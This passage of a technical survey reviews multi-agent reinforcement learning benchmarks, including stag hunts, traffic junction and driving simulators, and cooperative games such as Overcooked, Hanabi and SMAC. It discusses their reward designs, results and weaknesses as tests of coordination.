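| Harvest | 2 | 5 × 5 | young plant 1 to the picker, mature plant 2 to both | partner picks too early | patience; varying ease of discovery |
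| Escalation | 2 | 5 × 5 | 1 per joint step; penalty grows with the streak | partner leaves | measuring degrees of trust |
| Escalation Pong | 2 | video screen | 1 per hit to both; penalty grows with the rally | partner misses | learning from images |
| Stag hunt without penalty, Lerer and Peysakhovich | 2 | 8 × 8 | stag 5 each, plant 1, alone 0 | wasted time | joining a partner with an established convention |
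| MiniGrid stag hunt, Lee and colleagues | 2 | random layouts | stag 5 each, berry 1 | wasted time | testing exploration methods |
| Four-agent hunt, Huang and colleagues (2024) | 4 | grid with 1 or 2 stags | stag 10 split among hunters, hare 1 | too few hunters, or too many | adapting to new partners |
| Variable-threshold hunt, Huang and colleagues (2026) | several | 20 × 20 | stag 5 per required hunter, hare 1 | too few hunters | effect of the number required |
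| Resource-collecting hunt | 2 | 9 × 9 | both stag 4, hare 2, stag alone 0 | unreliable partner | testing robustness |
| Hunt with a team penalty | any number | grid | high for stag, lower for hare, team penalty for a failed catch | badly timed attempts | teamwork with strangers |

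## Traffic games, from grid junctions to driving simulators

A traffic game gives each learning agent a vehicle and a destination, rewards it for arriving and penalizes it for hitting anything. Agents must therefore avoid reaching the same place at the same moment, whereas a stag hunt requires two agents to reach the same square together. The smallest game described here has 49 grid squares, while one recent simulator uses the map of a whole city.

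### What a traffic game can test

When cars may drive anywhere on the road, they have to settle on a side. This takes prediction more than trust, since left and right work equally well. Pal, Philion and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Road Rules In Multi-Agent Driving Environments*, point out that agreeing on either side prevents head-on collisions and lets everyone drive faster.

Trust matters more where two cars want the same stretch of road, as at a merge. Suppose that getting through is worth 1 point, letting the other car go first costs d, and a collision costs K. If the other car yields with probability p, going pays p − (1 − p) × K on average, and waiting pays 1 − d. Going is at least as good when

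p ≥ 1 − d / (1 + K).

With a penalty of 5 for colliding and 0.1 for waiting, a driver should go only if it is at least 98% sure that the other driver will yield (computed).

Merging and yielding therefore resemble chicken, except that two cars that both wait gain nothing and still have to work out which one moves. If the cars share a reward, their interests no longer conflict, because a delay to either car lowers the reward for both. They still have to coordinate, but neither has a reason to insist on going first.

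A driver often has to decide before it can see the other car. It can slow down in case someone is coming, rely on a rule about who yields, or use a message from the other car if the game allows one. Researchers make the decision harder by shrinking the driver's view, adding noise to its sensors or limiting messages.

### The traffic junction game

Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, used a traffic junction to test whether agents can learn to send each other useful messages. In the standard version, two roads cross on a 14 × 14 grid. At every step, a new car enters from each of the four directions with probability 0.2, up to a limit of ten cars at once. The game gives each car one of three routes, always on the right-hand side of the road. A car's only actions are "gas", which moves it one square along its route, and "brake", which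 keeps it where it is. It leaves the grid when it reaches its destination.

Each car sees the 3 × 3 block of squares around it, including the identity, position and route of any car there. It can send messages to all the other cars. When two cars occupy the same square, the group loses 10 points and the game carries on. Each car also costs the group a little at every step, and this cost grows the longer the car has been on the grid:

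reward at each step = −10 × (number of collisions) − 0.01 × (steps since entering, added up over all cars).

Every car receives this same reward. An episode lasts 40 steps and counts as a failure if it contains at least one collision.

Under these numbers, caution is worthwhile. A car that drives straight across needs about 14 steps, and one extra step of waiting adds 0.15 to its total delay penalty, so braking is better whenever it removes a collision risk of more than 1.5% (computed). A car that stands still for the whole episode loses the group about 8 points (computed), which is less than the penalty for one collision. A traffic jam without a collision counts as a success, so reports should give the average delay alongside the success rate.

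The game tests whether cars that can barely see each other manage to take turns. Because the lanes are fixed and the cars share a common reward, it does not test how they choose a side or whether they are willing to yield at their own expense. The game has three levels of difficulty, and later papers usually call the standard version "medium".

| Version | Grid | Roads | Most cars at once | Chance of a new car at each entry point, per step |
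|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 7 × 7 | two one-way roads | 5 | 0.3 |
| Standard | 14 × 14 | one four-way junction | 10 | 0.2 |
| Hard | 18 × 18 | four connected junctions of two-way roads | 20 | 0.05 |

Training begins with light traffic. In the standard version, the chance of a new car stays at 0.05 for the first third of training, rises steadily to 0.2 during the second third, and remains there. Training takes about 8.6 million episodes in total.

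In CommNet, a method by Sukhbaatar and colleagues, each car's neural network produces a list of numbers, and every car receives the average of the other cars' lists before it acts. Because these numbers can vary smoothly, training can adjust what the cars send the same way it adjusts how they drive. The table gives average failure rates over five training runs.

| | Standard, network without memory | Standard, network with long-term memory | Easy | Hard |
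|---|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 20.6% | 9.4% | 15.8% | 26.9% |
| Messages made of fixed symbols | 15.8% | 8.4% | 1.1% | 28.2% |
| CommNet | 2.2% | 1.6% | 0.3% | 22.5% |

Adding memory cut failures by more than half among cars that couldn't send messages, so a fair test has to compare the same kind of network with and without messages. On the hard version, CommNet's advantage over cars without messages was about 4 percentage points, less than the standard deviation of about 6 points between runs. Messages helped more when cars could see less. CommNet's cars avoided collisions in 90% of episodes even with no view of their surroundings.

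Sukhbaatar and colleagues also examined the messages the cars sent each other, most of which were close to zero. In tests with only two cars, some of the other messages came from particular squares and coincided with the second car braking where the two might have collided. A map of braking positions showed that cars coming from the left never yielded to the rest. Nobody designed this right-of-way rule, and it probably doesn't minimize the total penalty, since delay is penalized more heavily for a car that has already been on the grid for a long time. But it works as long as every car follows it, and cars from another training run might well favour a different direction.

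On the hard version, *TarMAC* (2018) raised the success rate by letting each car learn whose messages to weight most. The rate was 74.1% without messages, 78.9% with CommNet, 84.6% with one round of weighted messages and 97.1% with two rounds. Adding a second round helped much more than lengthening the messages. This makes sense with several junctions, where a car's best move depends on what another car will do after hearing from a third.

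Success rates are now so high that they no longer separate the best methods well. *SCALE-COMM* (2026), for example, reports over 99% on the traffic junction. Some researchers therefore now study how few messages the cars need. In *MUTE*, Zuo, Huang and colleagues (2026) first train cars that send messages freely. They then estimate how much the group's expected reward would fall if the other cars did not receive a given message, and train the cars to stop sending low-value messages. On the hard version, the cars matched the best success rate while sending about 5% of the messages.

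Zuo and colleagues also deleted a growing share of messages at random and summarised each method's success across all levels of loss in one number between 0 and 1. On the hard version, the six methods they compared scored from 0.05 to 0.56, with their own scoring highest. This test is worth running when radio links are expected to be unreliable, because a method's score with perfect communication does not predict its score when messages are lost.

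Researchers still use the junction game partly because it is simple. *Learning what to say and how precisely* (2025) leaves out the popular StarCraft battle benchmarks because an agent there might succeed by exploiting local rewards instead of communicating well. Success in the junction game depends more clearly on the messages. But silent cars with memory still avoid collisions in about 91% of standard episodes, so the improvement over silent cars is more informative than the success rate.

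Results from different papers are often not comparable because the rules vary. Cars in *Decoupling Communication from Policy* (2026) have no view. In *HYGMA* (2025), they see a 5 × 5 block, and a collision ends the episode. The time penalty in *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) is a constant 0.01 per step. *Learning Multi-Agent Communication Protocol* (2026) lists rewards of −1 for a collision and 0 for a safe crossing, with no penalty for delay, so a car that never moves is penalized only if another car hits it.

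One variant, in *Unifying Agent Interaction and World Information for Multi-agent Coordination* (2025), involves trust. A car observes only its own route, and in one scenario an adversary corrupts messages before they arrive, so the car must decide how much to rely on them. The other cars share its reward and have no reason to deceive it, so the only doubt is whether their messages were altered in transit.

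### Messages on a foggy highway

In *Vehicle Communication Strategies for Simulated Highway Driving*, Resnick, Kulikov and colleagues (2018) studied messages between cars with continuous control of steering, acceleration and braking. Copies of one policy control twelve cars on a highway without lane markings. A car gains 60 points for taking its exit, loses 60 for crashing or missing the exit, and loses 0.5 at every step. It measures distances with simulated lidar, which sends out beams in many directions. In some runs, it also receives the position, speed, angle and recent path of nearby cars, in a format based on a US government proposal for messages between vehicles.

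In clear weather, messages made little difference to how many cars took their exit (93.9% with messages, 93.0% without), but cars with messages drove about 10% more slowly. In the foggy test, where fog shortened the range of the lidar, the rates were 88.8% with messages and 83.0% without. When training had also included fog, the gap widened to 85.7% against 70.3%. The size of this effect is hard to interpret because, according to the paper, only a tenth of the episodes in the foggy test had fog. If so, the drop from 93.0% to 83.0% means that cars without messages almost never took their exit in fog (computed).

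In the same experiment, the silent cars' 93.0% success rate in clear weather is measured per car. All twelve cars succeeded in only 63.5% of episodes. The junction game scores whole episodes, so its success rates are lower than per-car rates would be for the same driving.

Resnick and colleagues also let the cars invent their own messages, or choose which parts of the standard message to send. Neither option beat the fixed format, and training often produced cars that spent the entire episode turning in place.

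### Ten cars and two sides of the road

Lerer and Peysakhovich also tested their method for joining an existing group in a traffic game whose rules don't specify which side of the road to use. Ten agents start at random points on the edge of a grid and can move in four directions or stand still. Each knows its goal's relative position and can see other agents only if they are close. An agent that reaches its goal gets 1 point and a new goal. It loses 5 points for hitting another agent and 0.1 for hitting a wall. Training lasts 800,000 episodes.

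The researchers repeated the training 20 times and averaged the direction in which the agents moved at each point of the grid. They found that some groups had learned to drive on the left and others on the right, and that every group did well on its own.

The next experiment placed an agent from one run among nine agents from another. If the two runs had settled on different sides, the newcomer earned less than it had with its own group. The paper plots this loss as colours without giving a number, but a single extra collision cancels the reward from five goals. An agent trained in isolation cannot learn which side another group uses, so if both conventions are equally common, it will join a group with the opposite convention half the time.

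Adding 20 recorded actions to a newcomer's training corrected this. The researchers took two actions from each of the ten agents in the existing group and combined them with self-play in the same mix as in the stag hunt. The newcomer learned the group's convention and earned almost as much as an agent trained within the group. Imitation alone was not enough, as in the stag hunt.

The agents learned to drive only because the researchers phased in the collision penalty steadily over the first 400,000 episodes. With the full penalty from the start, agents could get stuck in a policy of never moving. An agent that stands still earns about 0, and one that moves does better only if it reaches more than five goals for every collision. Untrained agents move at random, so they reach few goals and collide often, and the first useful thing they can learn is to stop. Once they stop, they reach no goals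 and get no evidence that driving could earn more.

If the penalty starts at zero, it is still only 0.5 after 40,000 episodes, so one goal makes up for two collisions (computed). By the time it reaches 5, the agents already know how to reach their goals and only have to learn to do so safely. Standing still is much like foraging in a stag hunt, since it is the safe choice when the others are unpredictable. Someone who copies the game without the gradual penalty may end up measuring whether agents get stuck standing still instead of how they choose between left and right.

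### When agents develop road rules

Agents are unlikely to learn a rule of the road unless they do worse without it. Pal and colleagues studied what makes such rules worthwhile. Their cars move continuously on flat maps of a four-way intersection, a highway and real intersections from the nuScenes dataset of recorded driving. A car gains 1 point for reaching its destination and loses 1 for hitting another car or leaving the road. Smaller penalties encourage it to drive smoothly and quickly. All the cars share one policy, trained to maximize total reward. They sense their surroundings with lidar up to 50 m away, and the researchers degrade this by randomly deleting a share of the readings.

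With few cars at the intersection, the agents learned to circle as if at a roundabout, but with eight they kept to two lanes on the right-hand side. The lanes became clearer when the lidar lost 25% or 50% of its readings, although at 75% the agents learned poorly. The agents also obeyed traffic lights more often when there were more cars or when they saw less. A single car has no need to obey the lights, and a car with good sight can sometimes cross safely on red.

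A traffic game with few cars may not require conventions if agents can see everything. If none emerge, the designer should add cars or limit what agents can see before blaming the learning method.

Some of the other habits resembled human driving. At one nuScenes intersection, agents respected the right of way of whoever arrived first about 85% of the time. They also kept a safe distance from the car ahead in 98.45% of cases, compared with 99.56% for the human drivers in the recordings. The safe distance is the room a car needs to slow to the speed of the car in front, or

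(difference in speed)² / (2 × maximum braking).

The traffic lights had no fixed meaning. The agents received the state of the light as one of three numbers, and the researchers had to watch each trained policy drive to work out which number it treated as red. Two policies that each obeyed the lights could still collide at the same junction if they treated different numbers as red.

### Driving simulators

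Learning to drive from scratch can take billions of simulated steps. CARLA, a widely used simulator, renders realistic street scenes and is far too slow to run that many. Most large-scale training therefore uses simulators that represent each car by its position, size and speed. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) compares several of them. In the table, an agent-step is one decision by one agent.

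| Simulator | Source of maps | Road users | Traffic lights | Agent-steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nocturne | Waymo recordings | vehicles | no | 2,000 on consumer hardware |
| SMARTS | synthetic | vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists | yes | not given |
| Waymax | Waymo recordings | vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists | yes | 319,000 |
| GPUDrive | Waymo recordings | vehicles | no | 22,000 |
| PufferDrive | Waymo recordings | vehicles | no | 745,000 |
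| Gigaflow | synthetic, based on CARLA | vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists | yes | 530,000 on eight processors |
| TerraZero | Waymo, nuPlan and CARLA | vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists | yes | 1.3 million |

The speeds are for one server-grade graphics processor unless otherwise noted in the table. Readers should treat them with caution because the comparison comes from Applied Intuition, which built TerraZero. The company measured some of the speeds itself and took those of Nocturne, Waymax and Gigaflow from their developers. GPUDrive's developers report about one million steps a second, roughly 45 times the figure in the table (computed). Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to their more realistic settings. A team choosing a simulator should measure its speed with the number of cars and sensors it plans to use.

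Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, describe training in such a simulator in detail. They adapted PufferDrive to a map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to deploy the trained policy on a real car. The map has 436 km of lanes. Each scene covers 200 × 200 m and contains 32 agents, up to 48 stationary vehicles, and pedestrians who follow fixed paths. A car observes the 63 nearest objects and the 200 nearest pieces of road within 100 m, along with the traffic lights, its own speed and the next two points on its route.

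Training took eight to ten days on one graphics processor. The faster of the two networks gathered 630 years of driving experience in that time, or about 260,000 agent-steps a second (computed). This is roughly a third of the speed listed for PufferDrive in the table, though the training used different hardware and a modified simulator.

*Pictura* (2026), another simulator built on PufferDrive, supports much larger scenes, with over a thousand agents in one environment. It gives each agent a rendered view from its own position instead of a list of nearby objects, so the agent's input is closer to what a car's camera provides.

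Most of this work uses a single policy to control every car in a scene. GPUDrive and Gigaflow train this way, running hundreds to thousands of scenes at once, according to *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026). This saves computation, but a policy trained only with copies of itself can come to rely on how those copies drive.

Sisask and colleagues follow Gigaflow in making the copies behave differently, giving each car randomly chosen weights for the parts of its reward. A collision subtracts C × (1 + 0.1 × speed in metres per second), where C lies between 0 and 1, and reaching the next point on the route adds 0.25. At 10 metres per second, the most careful car (C = 1) loses 2 points in a collision, as much as it gains from eight route points, while a car with C near 0 loses almost nothing (computed). Each car observes its own C but not the others', so it has to judge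 from another car's movements whether that car will yield. Training therefore includes the same trust problem as the merge.

The side of the road, by contrast, is already decided. The lanes on the Tartu map have a direction, and cars lose points for driving against it. TerraZero also penalizes driving the wrong way. Wu and colleagues report that their policies drive on the left in cities with left-hand traffic without explicit supervision. This is useful for a driving product, but the cars adapted to existing lanes and did not have to agree on a side.

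### Results in the simulators

In a long self-play test, in which the same policy drove every car, Gigaflow's cars covered more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents in which they collided or left the road, according to Sisask and colleagues. Driving in CARLA is a harder test because the other cars follow CARLA's own rules. CARLA's driving score, out of 100, combines the share of the route completed with deductions for infractions. The table gives the results for Gigaflow and for the Tartu team's Transformer, the slower of the team's two networks.

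| CARLA benchmark | Driving score, Gigaflow | Driving score, Tartu | Route completed, Gigaflow | Route completed, Tartu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard 1.0 test routes | 93 | 29 | 97% | 84% |
| LAV | 99 | 17 | 99% | 80% |
| Longest6 | 92 | 23 | 99% | 67% |

The Tartu cars lost most of their points because of traffic lights, stop signs and unfinished routes, rather than collisions, so their low scores do not necessarily show that they could not cope with strangers. Across all three benchmarks, the Transformer had 15 collisions with vehicles and one with a pedestrian, which Sisask and colleagues consider broadly similar to Gigaflow's record.

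The researchers reviewed 110 red-light violations. About 84% happened when the light changed after the car had already crossed the stop line, which CARLA penalizes and the training simulator does not. In the other 16%, the car had learned to drive around the stop line by swinging into the oncoming lane, because the training simulator's stop line covers only the lane that enters the junction. Training had not rewarded stopping at stop signs, because the Tartu map does not distinguish them from yield signs. Of the 117 stop-sign violations the researchers watched, 62% happened when the car had nobody to yield to, and 14% created a dangerous situation.

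One failure did concern coordination. The car sometimes pulled out to overtake while another was approaching. Both braked in time but then stayed where they were. In terms of the merge, both had yielded and neither had a rule for who should move next. Cars became permanently blocked in 17% of scenarios, either this way or by stopping in a tight turn.

Wu and colleagues report that a TerraZero policy took first place on two different tests, val14 and InterPlan. Val14 is a standard test of driving on nuPlan's recorded scenes, while InterPlan concentrates on rare situations that require interaction with other road users. They trained the policy without any human driving examples. Its training scenes include construction zones, crashed vehicles, pedestrians who cross without warning, and cars that follow fixed rules, so the policy also meets road users that aren't copies of itself. These are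 the developers' own results and would be worth repeating independently.

### Junctions as learning agents

In traffic-signal control, the learning agents are the junctions, and the cars follow the lights. *Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Emergent Communication* (2020) sets up this problem in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator. Each agent receives an image of its own junction and chooses among the safe combinations of lights every five seconds. Cars released by one junction soon arrive at the next, so a junction that accounts only for its own queue can congest the next one. This makes signal control a good test of coordination across a network, but a poor test of trust between drivers, since the safe combinations rule out the dangerous conflicts in advance.

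### Choosing a level of realism

A grid is the best place to study conventions, since a plot of average movement can show which one a group has adopted. It also takes little enough compute to run many times. Lerer and Peysakhovich needed 20 runs to establish that two conventions existed. A team with only enough compute for one long run in a city simulator would see a single convention and might take it for the only one. But agents on a grid don't have to steer or brake in time, so a good score is no evidence of driving skill.

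Flat maps with continuous movement are a reasonable compromise for studying how sight, crowding and messages affect behaviour. Developing a car that can drive requires a city simulator, but the simulator makes poor scores harder to explain. The Tartu team had to watch recordings of more than 200 violations to find out that collisions contributed little to its cars' low scores.

At every level, collision rates need to be reported with a measure of progress, such as the number of arrivals or the average delay. Otherwise, the agents that never moved in the grid game, the cars that turned in one place on the highway and the two cars that faced each other in CARLA would all look safe.

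Private conventions show up only in cross-play. For example, the junction cars that never yield when they come from the left would be dangerous in a group that expects cars from the left to yield.

Simulators built on recordings create another difficulty if they replay the other cars, because a replayed car follows its recorded path whatever the agent does. If the original driver stopped to let someone merge, the replayed car will stop too, even if the agent approaches in a way that would have made a real driver keep going. If the agent brakes where the recorded driver did not, the car behind may run into it. A low collision rate among replayed cars therefore shows that the agent can avoid moving objects, but not that it can negotiate with other drivers. Wu and colleagues similarly object that most traffic models trained on recordings respond little or not at all to the agent's decisions.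 One way to measure the effect of replay is to run the same scenes with replayed cars and again with cars controlled by a policy that reacts.

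## Team games in which all agents share one reward

All agents receive the same reward in every game in this section, as they do in the traffic junction game, so no agent has a reason to let a partner down. The agents still have to find a good joint plan, and an agent that meets an unfamiliar partner has to adapt to a plan learned elsewhere. Researchers have found that agents often fail at both, and that some popular games test neither as well as their designers intended.

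### The climbing game

In the climbing game, two players each choose one of three actions, and both receive the reward shown in the table for that pair of actions. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues, 2020) takes the game from a 1998 paper by Claus and Boutilier. This report adds the letters as labels.

| | Second player: A | Second player: B | Second player: C |
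|---|---|---|---|
| First player: A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| First player: B | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| First player: C | 0 | 6 | 5 |

Both players do best if both choose A. At the start of training, however, each faces a partner that acts more or less at random. Against such a partner, A and B each lose more than 5 points on average, while C earns the first player 3.7 and the second 1.7 (computed). Both therefore come to favour C, which gives them a shared reward of 5. Once the first player settles on C, the second does better with B, and the reward rises to 6. The first player then does better with B too, for a reward of 7. They stay there because if either player tries A alone, both receive −30.

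If A and B were the only actions, a player should choose A whenever it is at least 47% sure that its partner will (computed). A is therefore risk-dominant over B, in the sense used for the stag hunt, and players fail to settle on A only because C leads them to B. Checking this critical belief would not reveal the problem, because it compares only the two equilibria and leaves out C.

Papoudakis and colleagues ran nine algorithms on 25 rounds of the game. Playing A throughout earns 275, and playing B throughout earns 175. Six of the nine averaged 175 over five runs, and the best average was 195. Two of the four algorithms that scored exactly 175 in every run did so despite training with a central network that receives the whole state.

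The same study includes the penalty game, which has two plans worth 10 points each, a safe plan worth 2, and a penalty if the players follow different 10-point plans. With a partner who acts at random, the safe action is better once the penalty exceeds 8 points (computed). All nine algorithms earned about 10 points a round with no penalty, but only 2 with a penalty of 25 or more. The risk of a mismatch can therefore lead agents to a safe but poor outcome, as in a stag hunt, even when no player can gain from the other's loss.

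### Four larger environments

| Environment | Agents | What each agent sees | When an episode ends | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level-Based Foraging | 2 to 8 in the studies below | the whole grid or nearby squares | the food is gone or time runs out | up to 1 |
| Overcooked | 2 | the whole kitchen | time runs out | points for each dish delivered |
| Hanabi | 2 to 5 | the other players' cards but not its own | the stacks are complete, the lives are gone, or the deck runs out and each player has had a last turn | 0 to 25 |
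| StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge | one per soldier, from 2 to 27 | units within a fixed distance | one army is destroyed or time runs out | share of battles won |

In Level-Based Foraging, agents move around a grid to collect food. Each agent and each food item has a level, and a group can collect an item only if its members' levels add up to at least the item's level. For example, agents of levels 1 and 2 can collect a level-3 item if they stand next to it and try to load it at the same time. An agent that tries to load such an item alone fails but isn't penalized, so the difficulty lies in finding the item and arriving together. A designer can make the task harder by enlarging the grid, reducing how far agents can see, or making every item require all the agents.

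In Overcooked, two chefs put ingredients in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and deliver it. Both receive the same reward for each delivery. The layout of the kitchen determines how much they need each other. In Cramped Room, either chef can do every step, and they mainly need to avoid getting in each other's way. In Asymmetric Advantages, each chef works in a separate area with different access to the equipment. In Coordination Ring, they carry ingredients and dishes around a loop, where they can easily block each other.

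*The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) describes Hanabi as a card game in which players try to build one stack of each colour in ascending order. The 50 cards come in five colours and are numbered from 1 to 5. Each player's cards face outwards, so only the other players can see them. On each turn, a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. A hint identifies all the cards of one colour or number in another player's hand, and uses one of the group's eight tokens. A discard recovers a token. Playing a card that doesn't fit on a stack loses one of three lives, and a group that loses all three scores 0. Many earlier studies instead scored such games by the number of cards played before the last life was lost, so older scores may not be comparable.

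The group can give at most 29 hints, too few to state the colour and number of all 25 cards it needs, so players must infer why a partner gave a hint. If someone points to a single red card, it is probably playable, since there would be little other reason to mention it. Experienced players also use a move called the finesse, in which one player gives a hint that seems certain to make a second player play the wrong card. A third player sees the mistake coming, concludes that they must hold the missing card, and plays it first. This gets two cards played for one hint, but a third player who doesn't know the trick will let the mistake happen.

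The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, or SMAC, consists of 14 battles from the video game StarCraft II. Each agent controls one soldier, and the game's built-in program controls the enemy. The agents can't send messages during a battle. They have to learn tactics such as all shooting one enemy at a time, or retreating while shooting so that a slower enemy never reaches them. In one scenario, six soldiers must block a narrow corridor so that 24 attackers can't surround them.

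### Scores with unfamiliar partners

Bard and colleagues tested the learning methods of 2019 in Hanabi. The trained agents did reasonably well with their training partners, though generally worse than the best hand-written programs. They played unreliably with unfamiliar partners, as one would expect if each pair had learned its own code. People who have never met can usually play a decent game because they work out what a hint is probably for.

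Overcooked produces a similar drop. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained ten agents separately with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, and paired each with all the others. They saved every tenth state from games between all pairs of agents, then repeated the training with more varied starting situations by choosing them at random from these saved states. Each agent still trained only with copies of itself, for the same total number of steps.

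| Layout | Self-play | Cross-play | Self-play, varied starts | Cross-play, varied starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Two of the five layouts show almost no drop, so a good cross-play score there is weak evidence that a method works. In the other three, practising from unfamiliar positions removed much of the drop. Gessler and colleagues conclude that most of the failures occurred because an agent did not know how to continue from an unfamiliar situation, such as finding a plate on an unusual counter, and had little to do with incompatible plans.

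In one guessing game, Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button lights an odd-numbered bulb for one animal and an even-numbered bulb for the other. Bob sees the bulb and guesses the animal. He needs no agreement with Alice about which button to press, because whether the bulb's number is odd or even always gives the answer. But if Bob trained with an Alice who always pressed the same button, he fails when a new Alice presses a different one. Training with an Alice who presses buttons at random lets him guess correctly with every partner.

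The evidence is strongest in Forced Coordination, where varied starts removed 87% of the gap between self-play and cross-play. They removed 58% in Counter Circuit and 40% in Coordination Ring (computed). Gessler and colleagues suspect that Coordination Ring has two equally good strategies, so some of the remaining gap may come from agents learning incompatible conventions. The pool of starting situations also included some created by the same agents that later served as test partners. This is acceptable for finding the cause of a failure, but an agent that must work with strangers would not have such a pool.

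People who play with these agents see the same weakness. Gessler and colleagues tried an online version with several trained agents and found that a human who left plates on several counters could halt play even in Cramped Room. The agents stood in corners or kept picking up an onion and putting it down. These observations are not measured scores, but they suggest that an agent can coordinate almost perfectly with its artificial partners and still be a poor partner for a person.

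### Hidden recipes in OvercookedV2

In response, Gessler and colleagues built OvercookedV2, in which chefs see only part of the kitchen and must cook a recipe that changes between episodes. A sign shows the recipe, but in the new test layouts only one chef can see it. The other must learn it from its partner, and a layout can penalize the delivery of a wrong dish. There are three kinds of test:

- In the grounded coordination layouts, the informed chef can pay to press a button that shows the recipe to its partner.
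- In the test-time protocol layouts, there is no such button. The chefs find out whether a delivery was correct and have to build a code from that feedback while they play.
- In the demonstration layouts, they have neither a button nor feedback, and one chef has to infer the recipe from the ingredients the other puts in the pot.

Agents that train together avoid the penalty for pressing the button by inventing a code, such as leaving a certain ingredient on the middle counter. A new partner that doesn't know the code may stop working or repeatedly deliver the wrong dish. The table gives self-play scores followed by cross-play scores for the simpler layout of each kind. Other-play is the method that found the 0.9 lever in the lever game. Fictitious co-play trains one agent to work with a population of partners, including their earlier, less skilled versions.

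| Layout | Standard training | Varied starts | Other-play | Fictitious co-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded coordination | 154, −55 | 156, −17 | 122, 4 | 64, 46 |
| Test-time protocol | 145, −81 | 161, −55 | 121, −3 | 35, 6 |
| Demonstration | 172, 36 | 170, 112 | 149, 47 | 22, 1 |

Varied starts no longer prevent failure in the first two layouts, so these layouts test something that the original game did not. In the demonstration layout, varied starts tripled the cross-play score, which suggests that unfamiliar positions still cause much of the failure there. In the three larger layouts, no method scored above 62 with strangers. Fictitious co-play has the smallest gap in the demonstration layout because its agents deliver few correct dishes with any partner, so the gap alone is a poor measure.

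### Winning battles without seeing them

By 2022, the best methods won nearly every battle in most SMAC scenarios. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) tested how much the agents needed to see to do this by training agents that received only their own identity number and the current time step. These agents had no information about allies or enemies, so they could only learn a fixed sequence of actions.

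In several scenarios, these agents won as often as agents with normal sight. At least one of the two algorithms tested learned a good fixed sequence of actions in all but four scenarios. Fixed sequences can work because each scenario always begins with the same soldiers in the same places, and little happens by chance after that. If nothing happened by chance, some fixed sequence would be as good as any policy. High SMAC scores therefore show that agents can discover an effective sequence, but in many scenarios they do not show that the agents respond to each other or to the enemy.

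The repaired version, SMACv2, randomly chooses the soldiers' types and starting positions before every battle. It also removes another regularity by giving each type its own sight and attack range. Agents that could observe only the time step did not learn a good policy in any scenario. Agents with normal sight won roughly half their battles against armies of equal size and very few when their 20 soldiers faced 23, so SMACv2 also left much more room for improvement than the original.

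Ellis and colleagues saw another weakness, which random starts do not remove. The agents' field of view was so wide that teammates usually saw the same things, and one agent rarely needed information that only another had. They added an optional challenge in which only the first agent to spot an enemy is certain to see it afterwards. With the strictest setting, that enemy stays invisible to all the others for the rest of the battle. The algorithms then achieved modest win rates at best, although they nearly solved some of the same battles when every agent could see all enemies in range. This challenge is therefore better suited to research on teamwork under hidden information than SMACv2 alone.

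### Conventions in place of observation and memory

Later work examines the same question in other benchmarks. In *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (multi-agent reinforcement learning), Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025) argue that agents often succeed through simple conventions, without working out what is happening or what their partners will do. The researchers built a prediction game in which four agents each choose an action and guess what the others will choose. Each agent sees the previous actions of two neighbours, and the group's reward is the accuracy of the guesses.

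Agents with sight and memory scored 9.97. Agents with neither still scored 9.23, because they had settled into action patterns that their partners could predict without looking. When programs that followed fixed cycles replaced two of the four agents, the scores of all the trained agents fell to between 4 and 5. In another experiment, agents trained from the start alongside such programs, which began each episode at a random point in their cycle. The agents with memory learned to identify the cycle, those without memory did worse, and those without sight failed.

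This is good evidence that the same learning method will use its observations when the task requires them and ignore them otherwise. It is weaker evidence against other benchmarks, because the prediction game directly rewards agents for being predictable, which makes repeating a pattern a sensible solution.

Tessera and colleagues therefore also examined existing games, including two-player Hanabi. Agents without memory did almost as well at Hanabi as agents with it, and the researchers conclude that this version of the game does not test memory-based reasoning. But they used only one learning algorithm, and the agents with memory may have failed to find the strategies for which memory helps.

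*Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026), a larger audit by the same team, takes this possibility into account. A Dec-POMDP is a team game in which each agent acts on its own partial view. The audit covers 37 scenarios and uses two common algorithms, with ten training runs for each version. It counts memory as useful only if agents with memory score reliably higher and their actions depend on what they remember. Memory met both conditions in 16 of the 37 scenarios.

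The table breaks this down and adds two statistical measures of teamwork. SMAX is a faster reimplementation of SMAC. MPE is a set of simple games in which particles move around a plane. MaBrax divides the control of a robot's body among several agents.

| Set of scenarios | Memory is useful | A teammate's information helps predict an agent's action | A teammate's past helps predict an agent's action |
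|---|---|---|---|
| MPE | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| SMAX, original maps | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| SMAX, maps in the style of SMACv2 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| MaBrax | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Hanabi | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Overcooked | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| OvercookedV2 | 0 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 11 of 11 |

Tessera and colleagues interpret the rise from 1 of 5 to 9 of 11 as a sign that the redesign of Overcooked worked. They find no such rise for the SMACv2 maps, though three maps are too few to draw a firm conclusion.

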